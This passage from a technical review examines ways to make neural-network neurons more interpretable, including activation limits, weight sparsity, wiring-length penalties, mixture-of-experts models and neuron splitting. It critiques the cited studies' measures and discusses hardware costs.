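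where TopK works as in a TopK SAE, leaving only the $K$ largest activations. This limits how many neurons are active but not how strongly they fire, so the network can't get around it by shrinking its activations. The researchers trained 35 models, with 256 to 16,384 neurons per layer and with $K$ set to 8, 16, 32, 64 or no limit. Their main model has 8,192 neurons per layer, of which at most eight, or about 0.1%, are active on any token.

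To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each of 100 neurons from the examples that activated it most. The model then used each description to decide which of 20 new examples activated the neuron. Half of them did, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
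| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, eight active | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The last two rows differ only in the limit on activity, which accounts for a gain of 0.2. Widening the dense model from 1,024 to 8,192 neurons added only 0.06, and the two dense models' intervals overlap. The researchers also trained and released several narrow sparse models, but the table includes none of them, so it can't show whether sparsity would do as well without the extra neurons, though Anthropic's example suggests it wouldn't.

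Every neuron outside the top eight contributes exactly zero in these layers, so weakly active neurons outside that group can't carry hidden features as they could with SoLU's LayerNorm. Weak activations among the eight can still be hard to explain. One neuron fires most strongly on a colon or dash after phrases like "something beautiful", just before a story reveals what the thing is. It also fires, at about a tenth of its peak, on "it" in a sentence about a foolish act. The score gives such cases little weight because active examples are sampled in proportion to how strongly the neuron fires.

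The researchers also looked for small circuits, meaning sets of neurons that can reproduce a prediction when all the other MLP neurons are set to zero. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons were enough to keep 95% of that probability, and removing them cut the probability to a fifth. Fifteen of the 16 prompts had a circuit of at most 50 neurons that kept 95% of the probability, and the median size was 12. For some prompts, removing the circuit made little difference, so other neurons could produce the same prediction.

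However, small circuits don't require an activity limit. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in ordinary language models are as sparse a basis for circuits as SAE latents, and that about 100 neurons could control a model's behavior on a grammar task. Korznikov and colleagues don't report circuits for their dense models, so it is unclear how much smaller the limit made the circuits.

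### What the sparse layer costs

Limiting activity raised the loss, but adding neurons lowered it again. The loss of the 35 models roughly follows

$$L=1.696\,M^{-0.038}K^{-0.015},$$

where $M$ is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256. Reducing $K$ from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and it takes about 2.3 times as many neurons to bring it back down. Compared with an ordinary dense layer, the price is higher, since the main model needed eight times as many neurons as the dense model with the same loss. It also has to compute the inputs to all 8,192 neurons in order to find the largest eight. Like Levy and Baxter's energy-efficient neurons, these save activity by using more width.

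The model still uses superposition in its residual stream. Each layer's 8,192 neurons write to only 256 dimensions, so their output directions have to overlap. With eight neurons active at a time, $k\log(d/k)$ is about 55, well below 256, so there is room to recover which ones fired. The limit on activity made the neurons more selective without giving each feature its own dimension in the stream.

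The model's output directions are known, so it can also be used to test sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE with the correct number of latents and the correct $K$ matched the true directions with an average cosine of only 0.465, where random directions would reach about 0.24. A transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. The SAE still reconstructed the outputs with a normalised error of 0.038, which is another case where good reconstruction did not mean finding the right dictionary.

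### Compressing 8,192 neurons into 1,024

Korznikov and colleagues then used the sparse layer to test whether a shortage of neurons makes them polysemantic. They trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons, and no limit on its activity, to reproduce the outputs of the main model's middle layer from the same inputs. Its normalised error was 0.078, so it reproduced most of the sparse layer's output with an eighth of the neurons.

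The toy model of superposition used random, independent features. The sparse layer's neurons learned what to respond to from text, so they have the uneven frequencies and correlations of features in real stories. The student also has to compute a nonlinear function, not just store features. Unlike in an ordinary language model, we know exactly which units produced each output. These neurons may not be the true features of the stories, but they are a much more realistic stand-in than random numbers.

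To compare the layers, the researchers averaged the activity of every student neuron over the inputs on which a given sparse neuron fired. About 20 student neurons accounted for 80% of that activity, while about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of a typical student neuron's total. One student neuron combined four sparse neurons with unrelated roles, including one that led to words for body parts and another to expressions of time.

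The figure of 150 nearly follows from the other one, so it is not separate evidence. If each of the 8,192 sparse neurons uses 20 of the 1,024 student neurons, then each student neuron is used by 160 sparse neurons on average. Both counts are also probably too high, because up to seven other sparse neurons are active whenever a given one fires, and its average includes the student activity they cause.

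The same problem affects a finding about which features share neurons. Sparse neurons that often fired together had more similar average patterns of student activity than those that rarely did. But two sparse neurons that always fired together would have identical averages even if the student represented them with separate neurons. The comparison therefore can't establish an apparent conflict with the toy model, where features that always occur together tended to stay at right angles.

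The weights are better evidence of mixing. For each student neuron, the researchers averaged the weights of the sparse neurons linked to it, counting stronger links more. These averages had a cosine of about 0.60 with the student's actual weights, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the links. The student's neurons are therefore only partly mixtures of the sparse ones, since at a cosine of 0.60 the average accounts for 36% of the squared length of a student neuron's weight vector.

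The experiment used features learned from language, and it supports the view that neurons share features when a network has too few neurons. But it doesn't isolate the effect of width, because the student also had no limit on activity. The dense language model with 8,192 neurons was much less interpretable than the sparse one, so a dense student of that width might also have been polysemantic. Training dense and sparse students at both widths, 1,024 and 8,192 neurons, would separate the effect of width from the effect of limiting activity.

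### Penalties can kill neurons

A penalty in the loss is more flexible than a fixed $K$, but training can satisfy it in unhelpful ways. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) built a language model whose MLP layers combine pairs of units with values between 0 and 1. One combination is high when both units are on, and another is high when the first is on and the second is off. Oskin penalised the absolute value of each unit to make it fire rarely, and added a "crispness" penalty of $v(1-v)$ to push its value $v$ towards 0 or 1.

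When the crispness penalty was too strong, units became constants that ignored their input. If $\mu$ is a unit's average value, then

$$\mathbb{E}[v(1-v)]=\mu(1-\mu)-\mathrm{Var}(v).$$

The crispness penalty is zero for a useful detector that outputs 1 on 5% of inputs and 0 on the rest, but it is also zero for a unit that always outputs 0. Training tended to produce the constant unit because it is easier to reach. Oskin fixed this by also penalising units whose variance was too low.

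In the resulting model, 78% of the units in the MLP layers were crisp and varied with the input, and the model performed as well as a conventional one. But a unit that switches on decisively for both French text and dogs would count toward that 78%, so the figure measures how clearly units fire rather than how many meanings they have. Abstract concepts were still spread over many units, and more so in deeper layers. A further penalty on units that fire together reduced the number of units representing one concept from 562 to one without lowering the model's quality, though Oskin did not measure whether it made the model worse at combining concepts in unfamiliar ways.

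### Do monosemantic neurons hurt performance?

Wang, Di and colleagues (2023) argued for the opposite goal in *Learning from Emergence*, proposing that large models perform well partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. When they switched off a neuron for French in models of different sizes, the loss on French text rose less in the larger models. They developed a training method that discourages monosemantic neurons and reported that it worked well on language, image and physics tasks.

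A larger model could have several neurons for French, so that losing one matters less even if each has only one meaning. Their measure of monosemanticity has a similar problem. For an activation $z$ with past mean $\bar z$ and variance $S^2$, it is

$$\phi=\frac{(z-\bar z)^2}{S^2}.$$

This score measures how unusual a neuron's activation is. If a neuron is 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 otherwise, it scores about 99 whenever it fires, whether that 1% contains one feature or ten unrelated ones. Discouraging high scores therefore discourages rare, strong activity, and any benefit to performance may have little to do with how many features the neuron responds to.

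Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, disputed the link between monosemanticity and model size. On a measure based on neurons' weights and biases, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters was more monosemantic than one with 6.9 billion, but one with 1 billion was less monosemantic than one with 1.4 billion. GPT-2 models showed no consistent trend either. Yan, Xiang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama models on human preferences with a penalty on correlated activations. With the penalty, activity became sparser and the models learned the preferences better.

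These results don't show that monosemantic neurons improve performance. Yan and colleagues mainly used cosine similarity to measure how much activation vectors differed between inputs. Rotating a layer's activations doesn't change this measure, so it can't distinguish selective neurons from mixed ones.

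## Can sparse wiring or wider networks make neurons monosemantic?

Limiting activity doesn't remove any connections, so a neuron can still receive input from the whole layer below it. Limiting connections has a different effect. Suppose a layer must carry two features, French and dogs, from two inputs to two outputs.

| Code | Neurons | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per feature | 2 | 4 |
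| The same code rotated by 45 degrees | 2 | 8 |
| One neuron for both features, with opposite signs | 1 | 4 |

Limiting the number of weights therefore discourages spreading a feature over several neurons, but it doesn't discourage putting two features on one neuron. Using separate neurons is better only because it avoids interference, and the layer must be wide enough to have a neuron for each feature. This suggests making layers wider while keeping most of their weights at zero.

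### Training with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models of this kind on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with dense matrices and reduced the number of nonzero weights over roughly the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. The optimiser still updated every weight, so training could restore a connection it had removed earlier. They also limited activity mildly, keeping a quarter of the activations at each point in the network.

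They then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. A node is a neuron or a single channel of either the residual stream or an attention head. For each task, a pruning procedure learned which nodes to keep, searching for the smallest set that reached a loss of 0.15 (a probability of about 86% for the right answer) with all other nodes frozen at their average activation. Circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models with the same pretraining loss.

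The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections, and works in three steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quote. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head, which copies information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies the value of the second to the end of the string.
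3. The sign of the copied value determines which closing quote the model predicts.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network. In a dense model with 2,048 residual channels, the two neurons alone would have 8,192.

Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It measures nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model fail. The complete model did fail on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

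These results are mainly about the size of circuits, and the evidence about individual neurons is weaker. Some, but not all, nodes in the string circuit had one meaning across all the training data. For harder tasks, the models still spread concepts over several nodes that also served other tasks, though less than dense models do. Widening a model without adding nonzero weights improved both its performance and its interpretability, which fits the weight counts above.

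### Do the circuits describe the model?

A small circuit can perform a task differently from the complete model. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on children's stories and replicated the main result on two of three tasks, with less clear results on the third. Drori then pruned for a circuit that performs a nonsense task, predicting "when" after a sentence about a woman and "is" after one about a man. The resulting circuit had about 30 nodes and was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, predicting "she" or "he", took about 10 nodes.

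In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". Drori pruned using only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could find the answer from Leo's gender or by choosing the opposite of Mia's. When both people had the same gender, the complete model was right 81% of the time, but many of the pruned circuits were almost always wrong, so they must have used the second rule. Some nodes also responded to different things in the pruned circuit than in the complete model. Drori blames the pruning procedure for these discrepancies, not the sparse training. He replaced removed activations with zero, while Gao and colleagues used their averages, and this made the circuits smaller but perhaps less faithful.

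Another problem with counting connections is that a model with fewer weights will have fewer in any part of it. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from trained image classifiers and extracted circuits for 100 image classes. These circuits had about a third and a ninth as many weights, respectively, as those of the dense model. But the dense model's circuits used 15% of all nodes on average, and pruning raised this by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points.

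This means the sixteenfold reduction overstates how much simpler the computation became, if we measure simplicity by the number of nodes a person has to understand. But it doesn't refute the result for language models, which had far fewer weights and adapted to the limit throughout training. When Drori counted nodes instead of connections, the circuits were still smaller on two tasks.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights instead of circuits. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed in a large body of text. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places. The rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%.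 The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text and keep working on text the language model hadn't seen.

| Model | Share of weights that are nonzero | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | about 1% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on stories | about 2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, same design and stories | all | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | all | 0.4% |

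The two models trained on stories are the fairest comparison. Out of every 1,000 possible weights, the sparse model has about 20 nonzero ones, of which two have a reliable rule for when they matter and 18 don't. The dense model has 15 with a rule and 985 without. So the sparse model has far fewer weights that we can't explain, though it also has fewer that we can. Even if each of a neuron's weights had a clear rule, the neuron could still have several meanings, one for each weight.

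### Charging for the length of connections

In a brain, a connection's length matters as well as its existence, because a longer axon takes up more space and uses more energy. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, added this cost to artificial networks with a method called brain-inspired modular training. They gave each neuron a position and minimised

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{\text{connections}} d\,|w| ,$$

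where $d$ is the length of the connection and $w$ its weight, with a similar penalty on biases. Gradient descent can get stuck with important neurons in the wrong places, so every few hundred steps the method also swaps pairs of neurons within a layer if this shortens the wiring. A swap moves a neuron together with its connections, so it doesn't change what the network computes.

Unlike a penalty on the number of weights, a penalty on wiring length can discourage neurons from sharing features. Suppose the input and output for French are at one end of a layer and those for dogs are at the other, one unit away. Two separate neurons can each sit directly between their own input and output, with no sideways wiring. If all the weights are 1, a single neuron that carries both features needs two units of sideways wiring wherever it sits between the two ends. When the features' inputs and outputs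 are close together, the extra wiring is short, so the penalty hardly discourages sharing.

The method produced some clearly selective neurons in small networks. One network had to output $x_1^2$, $x_1^2+x_2^2$ and $x_1^2+x_2^2+x_3^2$, and one of its layers ended up with only three active neurons, one for each square. Another learned to combine reorderings of four objects, and one of its neurons encoded whether a reordering was even or odd. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%. The error on the sum-of-squares task rose almost eightfold but remained very small.

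Later work has mostly studied modules, groups of neurons with many connections inside the group and few outside it. *Growing Brains* (2023) applied the same method to recurrent networks and reported that groups of nearby neurons came to share functions. *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025) found that modularity rose steadily with the strength of a distance-dependent penalty, while in other networks modularity seemed to peak at a weaker penalty. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) extended the approach to recurrent networks whose units have the measured positions of real cortical neurons.

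*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) replaced the absolute-value penalty on weights with one based on $\log(1+|w|)$, in agents trained by reinforcement learning. Over the same distance, the absolute-value penalty is equal for two weights of 1 and a single weight of 2. The logarithmic penalty is 1.39 for the two weights and 1.10 for the single weight, so it favours concentrating a signal on one connection.

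Modules can also form without a penalty on distance. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) used a penalty based on noise that grows with a neuron's activity, as it does when spikes arrive at random. A squared penalty on the weights did not produce modules. A plain penalty on activity could produce them, but it left some neurons permanently silent. Reducing the penalty on neurons with very small weights left fewer of them permanently silent, though deeper networks still had some.

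However, modular wiring doesn't guarantee selective neurons. In Zhang's image classifiers, removing 70% of the weights doubled measured modularity from 0.27 to 0.54, but the neurons that mattered most for each class were worse at distinguishing it from other classes than those in the original model. Further training without pruning also caused this loss, and pruning reversed part of it, so modular wiring had little effect on the neurons.

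### If only active neurons used computation

Elhage and colleagues expected that superposition would probably not be the best choice for a model if only its active neurons used computation. For example, if a shared neuron fires for French on 1% of inputs and for dogs on a different 1%, two dedicated neurons would together also fire on 2% of inputs, but without the interference.

Mixture-of-experts models partly meet this condition. Each layer contains several blocks of neurons, called experts, and a small network called a router chooses a few of them for each token. Unchosen experts use no computation, but every neuron in a chosen expert does, whether or not it fires. The argument therefore supports separating features into different experts more than separating them within one. The model must also store every expert in memory. These models should therefore have less superposition than dense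 ones, though they may still have some.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson tested this in the toy model in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025). They gave 100 features to a dense network with 20 dimensions, and to networks that divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Networks with more experts represented fewer features per dimension. The dense network had the lowest error at every level of feature sparsity, though the gap narrowed with more experts. So at equal total size, the experts reduced superposition partly by leaving out features, as an activity penalty does in a layer of fixed width.

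The measure is also in some doubt. It takes a weighted average over experts and divides it by the number active at once, which was one, two and five in the three networks. The paper describes the weights both as how often each expert is used, which would sum to the number of active experts, and as the router's average weights, which would sum to 1. If they are the router's weights, the extra division makes the networks with more active experts appear to have less superposition than they do.

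The prediction applies more to networks that use equal computation than to networks of equal size. Chaudhari and colleagues added experts to smaller networks while keeping the number of active dimensions fixed, so the total size grew. The average error fell, and features generally overlapped less. The sharp boundaries between dropping, sharing and separating features also disappeared. But these networks store features in a hidden layer with no nonlinearity. The paper also uses "monosemantic" to mean that features don't overlap, and doesn't test whether they line up with neurons.

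In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested neurons in 12 real language models. They trained classifiers to detect each of 58 concepts, including parts of speech, LaTeX and code, from between one and 64 neurons. In mixture-of-experts models, a classifier using a single neuron often did nearly as well as one using many. Single neurons did much worse in dense models. Among the mixture-of-experts models, single neurons did better in those that used a smaller fraction of their experts at a time. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%, scored higher than Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 25%.

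The number of parameters alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. OLMoE-1B-7B has about seven billion parameters and uses one billion of them per token, and its single neurons detected concepts better than those of a dense model that uses all of its seven billion. But two features of the test favour models with experts:

- Herbst and colleagues kept the best result for each concept. A dense model gets one attempt per layer, whereas a model with experts gets one for every expert in every layer. With 16 layers of 64 experts, for example, it would get 1,024 attempts.
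- They tested each expert only on the tokens that the router had sent to it. If 90% of those tokens contained the concept, a classifier that always answered "yes" would have an F1 score of 0.95, compared with 0.67 for a balanced set. A high score could then reflect the router's choice more than the neuron's selectivity.

A neuron that detects one concept well may also respond to others outside the 58. The study supports the prediction for real models but probably overstates the effect. A stronger test would give both kinds of model the same number of attempts and count how many unrelated concepts activate each neuron.

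### Splitting neurons without adding weights

Widening a network usually also adds weights. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) increased the width while keeping the number of weights the same. They split each neuron of a partly trained network into two or four, gave each new neuron a different share of the original's inputs, and copied the original's outgoing weights to all of them. They then removed the smallest weights until the network had as many as before, and continued training.

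In the clearest example, the network received 32 yes-or-no inputs in eight groups of four. It had to output "true" if all four inputs in at least one group were "yes".

| Network | Neurons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 78.7% |
| Inputs divided at random | 16 | 88.7% |
| Inputs divided with each group kept together | 16 | 99.4% |

The original network did not need to share neurons between groups, because eight were enough to give each group its own. Splitting may have helped mainly because training had failed to find a solution that kept the groups separate.

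Suppose we split each neuron into $\alpha$ parts and assign each input to one of them at random. Two groups of $k$ inputs still collide completely only if all $2k$ inputs land in the same part, which has probability $\alpha\cdot\alpha^{-2k}=\alpha^{-(2k-1)}$. For $\alpha=2$ and $k=4$, this is one in 128. A single group stays together with probability $\alpha^{-(k-1)}$, or one in eight, so a large network should have some neurons that still receive the whole group.

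A small network may have no neuron that receives all the inputs in a group. If we divide 32 inputs evenly and separately for each of eight neurons, about 43% of four-input groups will have no such neuron. This could explain why random splits produced only about half of the possible improvement here. The network can still detect a group that the split has broken up by combining several neurons.

On image classification, random splits did about as well as splits meant to keep related inputs together. Kong and colleagues take this as evidence that reducing collisions matters more than assigning features correctly. But on the Boolean task, where the correct assignment was known, using it made a large difference. The researchers acknowledge that their grouping method for images probably didn't find the true features, in which case both splits were close to random.

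The gains were largest in narrow networks and in tasks with many features per neuron, as expected under superposition. Networks with the same number of neurons and weights, but without separate shares of the inputs, generally did worse, so the extra neurons alone don't explain the improvement. Neurons' weight directions also overlapped less, and total feature capacity rose. Part of this is automatic, because neurons that read from different inputs have perpendicular weights, and adding neurons raises the upper limit on total capacity, which equals the number of neurons.

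Ivanov and colleagues describe another way to split neurons, which divides a polysemantic channel of an image network into several channels using the different patterns in earlier layers that excite it. This requires analysing each channel, whereas a random split doesn't require knowing any features.

### Hardware is built for dense arithmetic

A missing synapse uses no energy in a brain, but multiplying by zero on a graphics processor takes as long as multiplying by any other number. These processors do most of their arithmetic in units that multiply blocks of numbers at once. On Nvidia's H100, these units can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Scattered nonzero weights don't form blocks, so a program that skips the zeros usually has to use the slower part.

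From these speeds alone, skipping zeros would save time once fewer than about 6% of the weights were nonzero. In practice, Gao and colleagues found that it saved time only below 1%, presumably because fetching scattered numbers from memory also takes time. Weights arranged in a regular pattern, with at least two zeros in every group of four, can use the fast units, but this at most doubles the units' speed.

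Training is harder to speed up than running a finished model. The procedure of Gao and colleagues needs an update for every weight, including those currently zero, to decide which to keep. The optimiser also keeps running averages for all of them. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. Barez and colleagues reported in November 2026 that it was still difficult to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

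New chips might narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that they can't close it. A chip that allows any connection needs wires to carry each weight separately from memory to the right arithmetic unit, and those wires take up space that a chip built for dense networks can use for more arithmetic.

Kong and colleagues reply that it is reasonable to hold the number of nonzero weights fixed, because moving weights from memory often takes more time than the arithmetic. Sparsity reduces this time only if the software stores and loads the sparse weights efficiently. Splitting neurons also creates more activations to store and move. The researchers present their method as a test of superposition rather than something ready for practical use.

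The objection applies less to mixture-of-experts models, which skip entire blocks of neurons. The remaining blocks are dense, so they can use the fast units. Developers already use these models to get the performance of a large model with the computation of a smaller one. If the results of Herbst and colleagues hold up, this design also makes neurons more selective, although people chose it to save computation. But the saving comes from skipping whole experts, and a neuron that stays silent within an active expert doesn't add to it.

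Sparse models could also be useful without being efficient. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small networks called bridges that translate between their activations. They edited the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to carry the edit over to the dense model. The dense model then became much more likely to predict the other quotation mark. A similar edit for another task had a weaker effect. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) avoids training a new language model from scratch by rewriting a trained dense model's weights as combinations of sparse matrices. According to Zhang, this gives smaller circuits that reproduce the model equally well.
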